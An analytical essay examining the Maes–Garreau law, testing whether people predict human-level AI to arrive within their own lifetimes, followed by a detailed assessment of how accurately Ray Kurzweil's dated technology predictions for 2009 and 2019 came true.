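The Maes–Garreau law is the idea that people tend to predict that an exciting technology will arrive just before their own deaths, in time to save them. Predictions of human-level AI mostly don't fit this pattern. A looser version, that people expect AI within their lifetimes, fits about half the predictions in the database. It fits many more today, but mainly because forecast timelines have become so short.

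### Where the idea came from

In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea" at Ars Electronica, a technology and art festival in Austria. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, her former postdoctoral supervisor, attended and described the talk in his book *Flesh and Machines*. Futility Closet's *Lifeboats for All* (2013) reprints the passage. Brooks says Maes found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. She plotted each person's predicted date alongside the year that person would turn seventy, and the two matched in every case.

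Nobody can check this, because Maes didn't write up the talk or keep the data. Ars Electronica's *Genetic Art* (1993) confirms that the festival held a symposium on immortality, but Maes's text in the festival's archive, *Building Artificial Creatures* (1993), is about artificial animals. Brooks doesn't say how many people she plotted. A match for every person would be surprising in real data, so he may have been simplifying.

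Kevin Kelly, an editor of Wired magazine, turned the story into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on his blog, The Technium. He explains that some of Maes's colleagues expected the first superhuman AI to invent uploading almost immediately, so anyone who lived to see it could live forever. The law is also named after the journalist Joel Garreau. Kelly says Garreau noticed the same hope and extended the idea to other technologies, observing that once people can imagine achieving something, they tend to expect it within their own lifespans. Garreau himself tells readers, in an excerpt on BookBrowse's *Radical Evolution* page, that they will see much more human engineering "certainly within your prospective lifetime".

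Kelly defined the Maes–Garreau point as the latest date a prediction can come true and still be within the predictor's lifetime. He put it one year before the end of the predictor's life expectancy, so it is 29 years away for a 50-year-old who can expect to live to 80. His law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology" fall within this point.

Kelly also collected all the predictions he could find of the Singularity, the moment when superhuman AI makes the future impossible to imagine, and looked up the predictors' birth dates. In half the cases, the predictor would live to see the predicted date if they reached 100. This is weak support for a law about "most" predictions, since few people live that long. He acknowledged that he hadn't researched many predictions about other technologies.

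### Three separate claims

Kelly's law is weaker than the story that inspired it, because the predicted dates only have to fall before the predictor's death, while in the story they fall close to it. The explanation, that people hope the technology will save them, is a separate claim that could be false even if the dates fit. The table lists the evidence that would support each claim.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
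|---|---|
| Strict version: people date AI close to the end of their lives | Dates cluster around the predictor's expected death, and older people give shorter horizons |
| Weak version: people date AI at some point before they die | Most dates fall within the predictor's lifetime, even among older people |
| Wishful thinking: people choose these dates because they hope AI will save them | People with this hope give earlier dates than equally knowledgeable people without it |

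Kelly offered another explanation, that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own deaths and so expect whatever they can imagine to happen before then. This should affect predictions of disaster as much as those of rescue, whereas wishful thinking should affect only the predictions people want to come true.

### Comparing the dates with lifespans

Sotala tested both versions on the original database, in comments on Armstrong's *AI timeline predictions*. He assumed everyone would live to 80, and anyone already older would die at their current age. Of 65 predictions, 31 put AI within the predictor's lifetime and 34 put it later. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, 19 fell within the predictor's lifetime and 27 fell later. The weak version therefore failed narrowly, though Sotala counted all predictions and Kelly's law covers only favourable ones.

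The strict version did worse. Sotala compared the predicted date with the expected year of death for 37 people, and the two were within five years of each other for only six (16%). In their 2012 paper, Armstrong and Sotala found 12 such cases among 55 predictions (22%) and concluded that the evidence did not support the law. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) repeats that conclusion.

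The people on Sotala's list predicted AI at dates ranging from 41 years before their own deaths to 184 years after, and few of the predictions are near the median of two years after death. The median alone would therefore be misleading, because it appears to strongly confirm the law.

Sotala's list of 37 people can also show how much the result depends on the assumed lifespan. Maes used 70 years and Kelly used 100. The table applies all three lifespans to the list. The figures for 70 and 100 are approximate because shifting the expected death by a fixed number of years is slightly inaccurate for the oldest predictors.

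| Assumed lifespan | AI within five years of death | AI by the year of death |
|---|---|---|
| 70 years | 8 (22%) | 11 (30%) |
| 80 years | 6 (16%) | 18 (49%) |
| 100 years | 3 (8%) | 27 (73%) |

The strict version fails with any of these lifespans. The weak version clearly fails if we assume people live to 70 and clearly holds if we assume they live to 100, so a tester can get either result by choosing the lifespan. Testers should choose it before looking at the dates, preferably using life tables for people of each predictor's age, since someone who has reached 60 can expect to reach an older age than a newborn can.

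### How many matches would chance produce?

Some predictions would land close to the predictor's death even if nobody thought about dying. Suppose everyone expects to live to 80. Under the strict version of the Maes–Garreau law, a person's horizon is 80 minus their age. The table compares these horizons with those of people who always say AI is twenty years away.

| Age | Horizon under the strict version | Fixed horizon | Where the fixed horizon puts AI |
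|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 years | 20 years | 30 years before death |
| 40 | 40 years | 20 years | 20 years before death |
| 50 | 30 years | 20 years | 10 years before death |
| 60 | 20 years | 20 years | At death |
| 70 | 10 years | 20 years | 10 years after death |

The strict version of the law produces a perfect negative correlation between age and horizon, because each extra year of age shortens the horizon by a year, while a fixed horizon produces no correlation. The two predict the same horizon at age 60, so a researcher who surveyed only 60-year-olds couldn't tell them apart.

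Suppose the predictors' ages run evenly from 30 to 80 and everyone predicts AI in twenty years. Those aged 55 to 65 would then place it within five years of their eightieth birthday. That is 11 of the 51 ages, or 22%, the same share that Armstrong and Sotala found. Any other fixed horizon between 5 and 45 years would also give 22%. The exact agreement depends on the ages chosen, but the example shows that 12 matches out of 55 are no sign of even a weak tendency towards the strict version.

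A reader of Armstrong's post suggested pairing the real ages with the real predictions at random and counting the matches again, which would better estimate how many chance would produce. Judging by eye, Sotala thought the data looked roughly like a random pairing. He also noticed that younger people were more likely to predict AI within their lifetimes, as happens when horizons don't depend on age, because the young have more years left. Armstrong thought fifty-year-olds might be slightly more likely than others to predict AI just within their lifetimes, but a typical horizon of 20 to 30 years would produce that too.

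### The correlation between age and horizon

AI Impacts found a correlation of −0.017 between predictors' ages and how many years away they expected AI to be in its revised database. The correlation would be −1 if everyone followed the strict version of the Maes–Garreau law exactly, so the result looks decisive.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because one extreme prediction can hide a strong pattern. If 49 people aged 31 to 79 all followed the strict version exactly, the correlation would be −1. Adding one 55-year-old who expects AI in a thousand years would shrink it to about −0.10. The prediction of AI in 3012 could have a similar effect on the real list. Sotala's count is more reliable here, because an extreme prediction counts as only one miss.

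Following the same person over time would avoid the problem. If people predict that AI will arrive just before their own deaths, each person's predicted date should stay roughly the same as they age, and their horizon should shrink. I. J. Good's horizon instead grew from 16 years in 1962 to 24 in 1970. One person can't refute a general tendency, but the database contains several people who made repeated predictions, and comparing each person's predictions over time is a better test than comparing those of different people.

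Wording can also create a false link between predicted dates and lifespans. Suppose a 40-year-old who expects to live to 80 says that AI will arrive "within my lifetime". A grader who treats the phrase as a deadline will record a horizon of forty years, which matches the strict version of the law perfectly, but one who takes the midpoint will record twenty years, which doesn't. Brooks also refers to his own lifespan, but to say that a technology will come too late for him. His 2018 forecasts in *Predictions Scorecard* use the label "Not In My Lifetime" for things he doesn't expect before 2050.

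### Newer data on age

The 2016 survey of AI researchers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* measured seniority by years since starting a PhD, a rough substitute for age. Senior researchers placed AI slightly further in the future than junior ones did, the opposite of what the strict version of the law implies, but chance would produce a difference that large almost half the time (p = 0.47). The test isn't very sensitive, because the respondents' median career length was only six years and probably few of them were near the end of their lives.

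This survey also shows how easily the law can seem to fit. The median horizon was 45 years. If the typical respondent was in their early thirties, AI would arrive in their late seventies, just before they could expect to die. But the horizon was 30 years among respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 years among those who had been undergraduates in North America. The two groups' life expectancies can't differ by anything like 44 years, so something else must explain most of the variation.

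The best recent data on age come from a survey of the Swedish public by Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), *When Will AI Transform Society?* They invited a random sample of adults in 2024 and received 1,026 responses. People who thought a development would happen chose one of six periods, from less than a year to more than twenty years. The table shows how age correlated with the periods chosen for four developments. A negative number means that older people tended to expect the development sooner.

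| Development | Correlation with age | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | −0.07 | No |
| AI that does every job as well as people | −0.12 | No |
| A very large increase in unemployment | −0.13 | Yes |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | −0.19 | Yes |

All four correlations are in the direction the law implies, but they are small. The largest accounts for less than 4% of the variation in people's answers. Fors Connolly and colleagues also tested education, gender and self-rated knowledge of AI. Of their 24 correlations with expected dates in all, three were significant, though one would be likely by chance.

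Wishful thinking explains this pattern poorly. Medical breakthroughs are the development most likely to save an older person's life, yet their predicted dates have the weakest correlation with age of the four developments in the table. The strongest correlation is for uncontrollable superintelligence, which hardly anyone hopes to live to see. Kelly's idea that people can't imagine the world after their deaths fits slightly better, since it applies to disasters too. Self-rated knowledge could explain part of the superintelligence correlation, because older respondents rated their knowledge of AI lower, and people who gave lower ratings expected superintelligence sooner.

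The survey can't properly test the strict version of the law, because its last option was "more than 20 years". A 30-year-old who expects AI in 25 years would give the same answer as one who expects it in 50 years, just before their own death.

### Do people predict AI early because they hope it will save them?

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* argues that a wish to avoid death should affect predictions of uploading or the Singularity much more than predictions of human-level AI. Uploading might save a person directly, but a machine that does office work as well as a human wouldn't. So the law could hold for Maes's uploading enthusiasts but not for the people in the AI database.

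This is a good reason not to treat the database as a test of what Maes found, though its strength depends on what people expect AI to do. Maes's colleagues thought superhuman AI would quickly invent uploading. For someone who believes that, an early date for AI is almost as comforting as an early date for uploading. The database mixes people who believe this with people who don't, so separating them would make a better test, especially if the same people also gave dates for uploading.

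Neuroscientists' forecasts suggest that most of them don't expect to live long enough to be uploaded. In a survey described in *What are memories made of?*, they estimated when someone would first emulate a whole human brain, which uploading would require. The median answer gave a 50% chance by about 2125, when a neuroscientist who is 30 today would be almost 130. Even the median date for a 10% chance was 2075. These neuroscientists answered a questionnaire, whereas Maes looked for people who had made public predictions. Someone who expects uploading in 2125 has less reason to announce it, so her plot could have shown dates within the predictors' lifetimes even without wishful thinking.

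Maes's colleagues who were counting on uploading were all men. She suggested that women might want it less because pregnancy and birth already give them a more physical experience of making a copy of themselves. If she was right, and if wanting to upload leads people to predict earlier dates, men should predict AI sooner than women do. Neither the 2016 survey of researchers nor the Swedish survey found a significant difference between men and women, but few women answered the 2016 survey and neither survey asked about uploading.

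AI Impacts counts the failure of the law as evidence against wishful thinking in general. That goes too far, because the law covers only wishes that depend on how long someone has left to live. Suppose everyone's honest estimate is forty years, but they all say twenty because they would like to see AI soon. Their predictions would be biased by twenty years, but would not correlate with age.

AI Impacts suggests testing for wishful thinking more directly, by checking whether people who think AI will be good for society also expect it sooner. The 2026 expert panel allows a rough version of this test. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 70% of superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. Superforecasters also gave the earliest date for AI that completes eight-hour software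 tasks, and the public gave the latest. This is consistent with wishful thinking, but there are only three groups, and knowing more about AI could make people both more hopeful and inclined to expect progress sooner.

Other forecasters expect AI soon and fear it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected human-level AI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. They may have been wrong about the dates, but it is unlikely that so many of them chose early ones because they hoped AI would save them from death.

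### Ray Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil, born in 1948, seems at first to fit the law perfectly. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029. He expects the Singularity by 2045, when people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. He also expects "longevity escape velocity", when medicine adds at least a year to remaining life expectancy every year. PJ Media's *The World's Top Futurist Predicts We're 10 Years From Immortality* (2024) puts this between 2029 and 2035. The table compares these dates with a lifespan of 80 years, which for Kurzweil would end in 2028.

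| Prediction | Date | Kurzweil's age | Years after turning 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do everything a human can | 2029 | 81 | 1 |
| Longevity escape velocity | 2029–2035 | 81–87 | 1–7 |
| Singularity | 2045 | 97 | 17 |

By Armstrong and Sotala's method, Ray Kurzweil's 2029 date would fit the strict version of the law, since it is within five years of his expected death. But it would fail the weak version, because he would be expected to die a year before that date. His 2045 date fails both versions.

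Kurzweil doesn't expect to die at 80, however. If he lives until longevity escape velocity arrives, he may have no expected year of death, and so no date for his Maes–Garreau point. Any prediction he makes would then fit the weak version of the law but could not fit the strict one. A grader has to decide whether to use the life expectancy in official tables or the one the predictor believes in. Official tables give a test that works the same way for everyone, but the predictor's own estimate is more relevant to wishful thinking, since people's hopes depend on how long they think they will live.

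Kurzweil's date for longevity escape velocity fits Maes's story best, because it would save him at about the age when he might otherwise die, but that doesn't show why he chose it. His dates have also stayed fairly steady. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* says that his 2005 book put the Singularity at 2045, and that he now expects it some time in the 2040s. Someone dating AI by his own death would keep his dates steady, but so would someone calculating them from a steady trend, and Kurzweil bases his forecasts on trends in computing power. A person born in 1978 who used the same trends and method would get the same dates without being suspected of trying to escape death.

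### Why short forecasts leave little to test

When forecasts place AI only a few years away, almost everyone expects it within their lifetime, whatever their motives. The table shows the oldest a person could be and still reach the median date by age 80, for some of the forecasts from the previous section.

| Forecast | Horizon | Oldest age that fits the weak version |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey of AI researchers | 45 years | 35 |
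| 2023 survey of AI researchers | 24 years | 56 |
| 2026 expert panel | 24 years | 56 |
| Metaculus, general AI, July 2026 | About 4 years | 76 |

In 2016, a 50-year-old who agreed with the median forecast would have expected to die before AI arrived. In 2026, a 50-year-old who agrees with the panel's median expects to live to see it, as does nearly everyone who agrees with Metaculus. The weak version has become true of many more people without any increase in their fear of death. The Metaculus forecast still put AI fifty years away in 2020, so a typical 40-year-old forecaster there would have gone from contradicting the weak version to fitting it within six years.

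Short forecasts have the opposite effect on the strict version, because hardly any young person with a short timeline can fit it. A 30-year-old who expects AI in 2030 puts it almost half a century before their own death, and the young professionals in Epoch AI's sample would mostly be in middle age by 2040.

Older forecasters could still provide a useful test. A 70-year-old in 2026 who expects to live to 80 would die in 2036, fourteen years before the panel's median date. If forecasters of that age gave much earlier dates than younger colleagues with the same knowledge and experience, while people in their thirties and forties all gave similar dates, that would be better evidence for the law than anything in the database.

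## How accurate were Ray Kurzweil's dated predictions?

Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019 came true far less often than he claims, though graders disagree widely about how often. Most people in the database of AI predictions gave a date for human-level AI and little else that anyone can check yet. Kurzweil also made hundreds of dated predictions about computers, schools, medicine and war, and many of those dates have passed.

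Most of Kurzweil's dated predictions come from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 as if each year had already arrived. He based them on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. It holds that the capacity and price-performance of information technology grow exponentially, and that when one technology reaches its limits, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes.

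Kurzweil graded his own predictions for 2009 in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). Armstrong had volunteers grade them in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), and in 2020 he did the same with the predictions for 2019. The software engineer Dan Luu (2022) graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia. For the volunteers, the table gives the share of all verdicts that were "true" or "weakly true".

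| Grader | Year predicted | Statements | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | About 24% |
| Luu | 1985 to 2019 | 59 | 7% |

### What the volunteers found

Armstrong first picked ten of the 172 statements about 2009 at random and graded them himself. He found five at least partly true, four at least partly false and one impossible to classify. Since one person's judgement is unreliable, he then asked for volunteers to grade all 172 as "true", "weakly true", "cannot decide", "weakly false" or "false". Nine people took part, most of whom graded only some of the statements. 46% of their verdicts were "false" or "weakly false", and 42% were "true" or "weakly true". Giving each person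 equal weight, however many statements they had graded, made little difference.

Malo Bourgon organised a separate grading on Youtopia, a website where volunteers collected points. This group was harsher, with 57% of its verdicts "false" or "weakly false". The difference between the groups may partly reflect who graded which statements. Luu counted only 506 verdicts in Armstrong's data, about three per statement, and most volunteers had graded fewer than half the statements.

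The 2019 grading was much more thorough. Between them, 34 people graded 105 statements, and 24 of them graded every one. This produced 3,078 verdicts, about 29 per statement. Armstrong told the graders to judge the world as it was in 2019 and ignore the pandemic that had just begun. Half of the verdicts were "false" and 15% were "weakly false". About 12% were "true", 12% "weakly true" and 10% "cannot decide".

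The volunteers agreed with one another moderately well. On a scale from 1 ("true") to 5 ("false"), the standard deviation of the verdicts on a statement averaged 0.97. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, about 1.4 if the verdicts were spread evenly over the scale, and 2 if half were "true" and half "false". The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they called false. All five came from Kurzweil's description of virtual reality, in which phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images and people would often prefer virtual touch even with a human partner nearby.

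The volunteers gave their highest accuracy rating to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue. They gave their second highest to the prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. Armstrong thought both deserved credit, since many people in 1999 expected utopian changes, and he considered the privacy prediction far from trivial. The volunteers disagreed most about whether it was now "rarely an issue" for a student not to have a computer.

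Kurzweil generally did worse on hardware than on software. He expected computer circuits to be commonly built from three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes by 2019, but chips were still made of silicon. A reader of Armstrong's results pointed out in 2020 that speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had become good only in the previous few years, and that the methods of 1999 gave little reason to expect such progress. But Luu thought phone translation was still comically bad in 2022, though it could help a tourist get around. He marked Kurzweil's translation prediction for 2019 as right only because it required little more than an improvement on 1999.

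The drop from 42% for 2009 to 24% for 2019 suggests that Kurzweil was less accurate over twenty years than over ten, as one would expect. But the two gradings used different statements and different volunteers, so the size of the drop means little.

### Kurzweil's grades for himself

Early in 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions for that year, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. By October he was counting 147 predictions from the same book, and he graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong.

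Some of his grades depend on very generous definitions.

| Prediction for 2009 | Kurzweil's grade | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Most portable computers have no keyboard | Correct | Music players, cameras and phones are portable computers |
| Personal computers are commonly embedded in clothing and jewellery | Correct | People carry phones in their pockets and wear music players on their clothes |
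| People typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around them | Essentially correct | Phones, cameras, headsets and printers all contain computers, and some processors have several cores |

The first is defensible, because he had written about devices that make calls and give directions, not just laptops. The other two are much weaker. A phone in a pocket is not embedded in clothing, and few people would call a processor with four cores four computers.

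John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, criticised this kind of grading in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). He thought that Kurzweil got a lot right, but that his clearest successes were often unoriginal and most of his other predictions had too many loopholes. For example, admirers praise Kurzweil for predicting in 1990 that ordinary people would use computer networks for information and shopping. But the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals in 1987 to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers.

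Rennie's example of a loophole was Kurzweil's 2005 statement that computers would "disappear" by 2010. If this meant that phones and other small devices would take over many of their functions, it was already happening when he said it. Rennie also noticed that Kurzweil often attached a doubtful claim to a safe one. Kurzweil was right that people in 2009 would mainly use light portable computers, but in the same passage he predicted that rings and pins would contain computers with high-resolution displays.

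Kurzweil's main defence is that his critics choose their examples unfairly. When a Forbes writer called the 2009 predictions mostly inaccurate, he replied that the headline was "blatantly inaccurate" and again pointed to his 147 predictions, according to 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Defends His Predictions* (2012). He is right that a critic can't calculate a success rate from seven or eight failures. But Armstrong's volunteers graded the whole set and judged less than half of it correct, so selective criticism can't explain the gap between their score and his.

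Kurzweil also changed his defence of particular predictions. He had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009. In his reply to Anissimov, he wrote that "many if not most" semiconductors were already three-dimensional. IEEE Spectrum cited a market survey's forecast that such chips would make up only about 6% of the market outside memory by 2015. In his October report, Kurzweil limited the claim to chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices and mentioned a similar 6% forecast, but he still rejected the critic's judgement that the prediction was false.

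At least one other futurist has also given himself high marks. Hinesight's *More on technological forecasting accuracy* grades its author's own team's forecasts from the 1990s as 66% correct and another 22% essentially correct. He may have been a better forecaster than the volunteers thought Kurzweil was, but people who grade themselves also know what they meant, and can give themselves credit for it even if they wrote something else.

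### Why the scores differ so much

Kurzweil counted 108 predictions, and later 147, in text that Armstrong divided into 172 statements. A grader can change the score just by splitting or joining claims. For example, Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 "intelligent roads" would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first claim false and the second true. The table shows three ways to score the two claims.

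| Method | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate claims | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| One claim that needs both parts to be true | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Two claims, with the intelligent roads worth four times as much | 1 of 5 | 20% |

Readers of *Assessing Kurzweil* argued about which method was fair. One said the sentence makes two independent assertions, so each should count. Another replied that the remark about local roads adds almost nothing, because Kurzweil had already said intelligent roads would be mainly for long journeys. The second argument is better, because anyone who expected roads to stay the same would also have been right about local roads. A score of 50% therefore gives Kurzweil half the credit for a change that didn't happen.

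The same choice affected Armstrong's original sample of ten. A reader who graded those statements from memory put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10–20%, while Armstrong had found half of them at least partly true. The reader thought the scores differed mainly because he required every part of a statement to be right, while Armstrong could call a statement weakly true if most of it was right. He added that grading each sentence separately would have given Kurzweil a higher score.

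Claims that depend on one another can also distort a score. Suppose a forecaster makes twenty unrelated predictions, of which ten come true, and ten more that all require convincing virtual reality. If virtual reality doesn't become convincing, the forecaster scores 10 out of 30, or 33%. Counting those ten as one failure raises the score to 10 out of 21, or 48%. A forecaster can also inflate a score by splitting one correct prediction about faster chips into separate ones about laptops, phones and supercomputers.

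#### Words such as "common"

Kurzweil's critics and defenders often disagree about how widespread a technology had to be for a prediction to count as correct. One reader noticed that Kurzweil seems to call a technology "common" once people can buy it, and "typical" once it is no longer surprising to see. Most people would expect a common technology to be in wide use. For example, Kurzweil predicted that phone translation would be "commonly used" by 2009, and he defended this by pointing to apps that came out in the second half of that year.

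Admirers can also repeat a prediction in a weaker form. *Machines of Loving Grace* credits Kurzweil with predicting that drones would be commonplace in military conflicts by 2009, which can fairly be called a success. But he had written that unmanned aircraft would dominate warfare. He defended this by citing the many drones the United States was using in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which is well short of dominating warfare in general.

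A useful check on a generous reading is whether it would have made the prediction true on the day it was written. Kurzweil predicted that computer displays built into glasses would project images into people's eyes. In 2010 he counted this as correct because some such displays existed, and said he had never claimed they would be common. Luu points out that pilots were already using head-mounted displays in 1999, so if a few specialised devices were enough, the prediction was already true then and Kurzweil had predicted almost nothing.

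#### Late and easy predictions

Kurzweil argues that a prediction a few years late should still count, because he made his predictions for decades, not exact years. He predicted that the fastest supercomputer in 2009 would perform 20 quadrillion operations a second. IBM was building one that would reach this speed in 2012, so he said the prediction was off by a few years. A critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong".

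Both descriptions are reasonable. In late 2010 the fastest supercomputer had only about an eighth of the predicted speed. But if performance doubles every year, it grows eightfold in three years, so a forecast that is eight times too high is off by only three years. Forecasts of fast exponential growth therefore look much better when their errors are measured in years rather than in speed.

The volunteers' scores don't account for how hard each prediction was. In the 2019 grading, Armstrong told them to ignore difficulty, and said that "people will breathe oxygen" should count as true. Luu found that Kurzweil's successes tended to be dull, such as the prediction that the world economy would not collapse by 2019. Others, such as the wider use of cochlear implants, mostly required an existing trend to continue. People sometimes excuse Kurzweil's low scores by saying that his predictions were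 bold, but Luu replies that this defense works only if some of the bold ones came true.

Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, because the predictions were so specific. But nobody knows what score chance would give, since there is no obvious way to generate random predictions about the future. Comparing Kurzweil with other people writing in 1999 would be more useful. One reader suggested asking non-experts which of Kurzweil's new predictions they agreed with and checking the results ten years later. Another remembered marking agreement and disagreement in the margins of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as a high-school student, and offered to look for the copy. Either test would favour the people judging Kurzweil's predictions, because it is easier to judge a prediction than to think of it.

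Some disagreements between Kurzweil and the volunteers are about facts. The volunteers may not know that a technology exists, and Kurzweil may think it is more widespread than it is. A reader proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's evidence and counting how many changed their verdicts. This would help separate disagreements caused by ignorance from disagreements about wording, which more evidence can't settle.

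### Karnofsky's and Luu's opposite verdicts

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, commissioned a study from Arb Research to find out whether long-range forecasting is hopeless. *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) reports the study. Arb graded predictions from the nonfiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Karnofsky chose them because they were famous for their stories, not for being right about the future.

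Arb collected 475 files, about a third of the nonfiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein. It also rated how difficult each prediction was, from those already generally known to those that no trend suggested. Karnofsky ignored the few predictions with horizons shorter than thirty years. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. Karnofsky was most impressed by Asimov, whose successes were often detailed and not obvious. He thought Heinlein's successes were much weaker, because they included predictions like the one that nobody would invent time travel.

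Using Armstrong's two gradings, Karnofsky placed Kurzweil's record between "mediocre" and "fine", and thought he was too aggressive overall but had some notable successes. Luu, who wanted to find out which forecasting methods work, thought Kurzweil's record was very poor. He gave Kurzweil 4 out of 59, or 7%, and said that including some doubtful cases could make it 7 out of 62, or 11%. Of the other futurists he could score from Wikipedia's list, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%.

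Luu accuses Karnofsky of repeatedly rounding up. Karnofsky counts "weakly true" as a success, while Luu thinks anything short of "true" is false as written. Luu also objects to pooling the volunteers' verdicts, because 12% of verdicts being "true" doesn't mean 12% of statements were true. If one volunteer in ten calls every statement true and the rest call every statement false, 10% of the verdicts are "true", even though most volunteers rejected every statement.

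Luu averaged the verdicts on each 2019 statement instead. Only 3 of the 105 statements had an average that rounded to "true". This measure is too harsh because a few dissenters can move an average a long way. If 26 of 30 volunteers call a statement true and four call it false, the average is 1.53, which rounds to "weakly true". Averaging also reduces the number of clear failures. Half of all verdicts were "false", but only 30% of the statements (32 of 105) had an average close enough to 5 to count as false.

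Luu's other objection, that volunteers could skip statements, is weak against the 2019 grading. The volunteers gave 86% of the possible verdicts, and excluding the four who skipped around made no real difference. The objection is much stronger against the 2009 grading, which had about three verdicts per statement.

Luu's own score has weaknesses too. He graded the predictions alone, used Wikipedia's summaries instead of Kurzweil's book, and required every part of a prediction to be right. For example, Kurzweil predicted that both neural networks and genetic algorithms would be widely used by 2019, and Luu marked this wrong because it required both. Neural networks were widely used by then, so someone who had trusted Kurzweil in 1999 would have learned something important. The 7% score is a fair reason not to take his predictions literally, but it gives no credit for partial successes like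 this one.

Even so, "fine" is too generous for Kurzweil. In the larger and better of Armstrong's gradings, volunteers called Kurzweil's statements false or weakly false almost three times as often as true or weakly true. In 2014, before the 2019 predictions came due, Armstrong and colleagues had called his predictions surprisingly good but his own assessment of them very inaccurate. They thought this cast some doubt on his later predictions.

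### Was Kurzweil right but ten years late?

Some of Kurzweil's defenders say he describes the future correctly but expects it too soon, and that his predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If everything happens ten years late, his 2019 predictions should be mostly true in 2029. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, that should happen in 2039. One reader of the 2019 results gave the ten-year delay a 15% chance of being right and the doubling 25%, so he thought both were probably wrong.

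A rising score alone would not support either version. Armstrong notes that many of the predictions will stay true once they come true. If technology keeps advancing, almost any list of predicted inventions will look better every decade, even one by someone with no special insight. Kurzweil's predictions would show that he was right but late only if they came true at about the time the theory implies. Armstrong suggested grading the 2019 list again in 2029 and 2039.

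Luu's comments give a rough idea of how some of the earlier predictions looked in 2022.

| Prediction | Kurzweil's date | Luu's view in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines help blind people read text and find their way | Early 21st century | Partly possible after 2010, thanks to deep learning |
| Phones translate conversations | Early 2000s | Possible, but works poorly |
| Robotic legs let people with paraplegia walk | Early 2000s | Not in meaningful use |
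| Cables are disappearing | 2009 | Still nowhere near true |

The delays differ. Some software arrived about a decade late, but more than ten years after the predicted dates, robotic legs had still not arrived and cables had not disappeared. This fits Armstrong's expectation that some predictions would be right, some early and some simply wrong, with no constant delay.

Life expectancy fits the idea of a ten-year delay even less well. In 2001 Kurzweil expected longevity escape velocity within ten years. By 2016 he was predicting it for 2029, which was 18 years after his original deadline and still 13 years away. Luu traces part of the mistake to Kurzweil's claim that life expectancy was already rising by almost half a year every year. The actual rise was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up.

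A prediction may also come true late for an unrelated reason. Kurzweil predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would be remote by 2019. Both predictions seemed to come true in 2020 because of the pandemic. A grader who allows one extra year would have to count them as right, even though Kurzweil had expected better technology to make remote contact normal.

In 1999, Kurzweil predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2029, thirty years later. A ten-year delay would move that date to 2039, and doubling the wait would move it to 2059. His record on robotic legs or nanotube chips is a poor guide to this date, because he was generally better at predicting software and AI has progressed much faster since 2019 than most of the areas where he failed.

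### The prediction for 2029

As of December 2026, Kurzweil's best-known prediction has three years left to run. Its two versions could easily get different grades. The narrower one is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him on the broader one, that AI will by then be able to "do everything that any human being can do". The broader version is not true yet, since machines still can't do much manual work, and Kurzweil would have to say how many exceptions he allows.

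Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on the narrower version of the prediction in 2002. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the money goes to charity (Kurzweil, 2002, *A wager on the Turing test*). The rules are stricter than those of Turing's five-minute game. According to Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, each session must have at least three trials, and in each trial judges vote after a set of interviews. The language models that passed five-minute tests in 2025 therefore didn't win the bet for Kurzweil.

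Kurzweil himself has not been quick to claim success. When people claimed in 2014 that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, he found it lacking and published a transcript of his conversation with it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that he expected a long period of dubious claims before a computer really passed.

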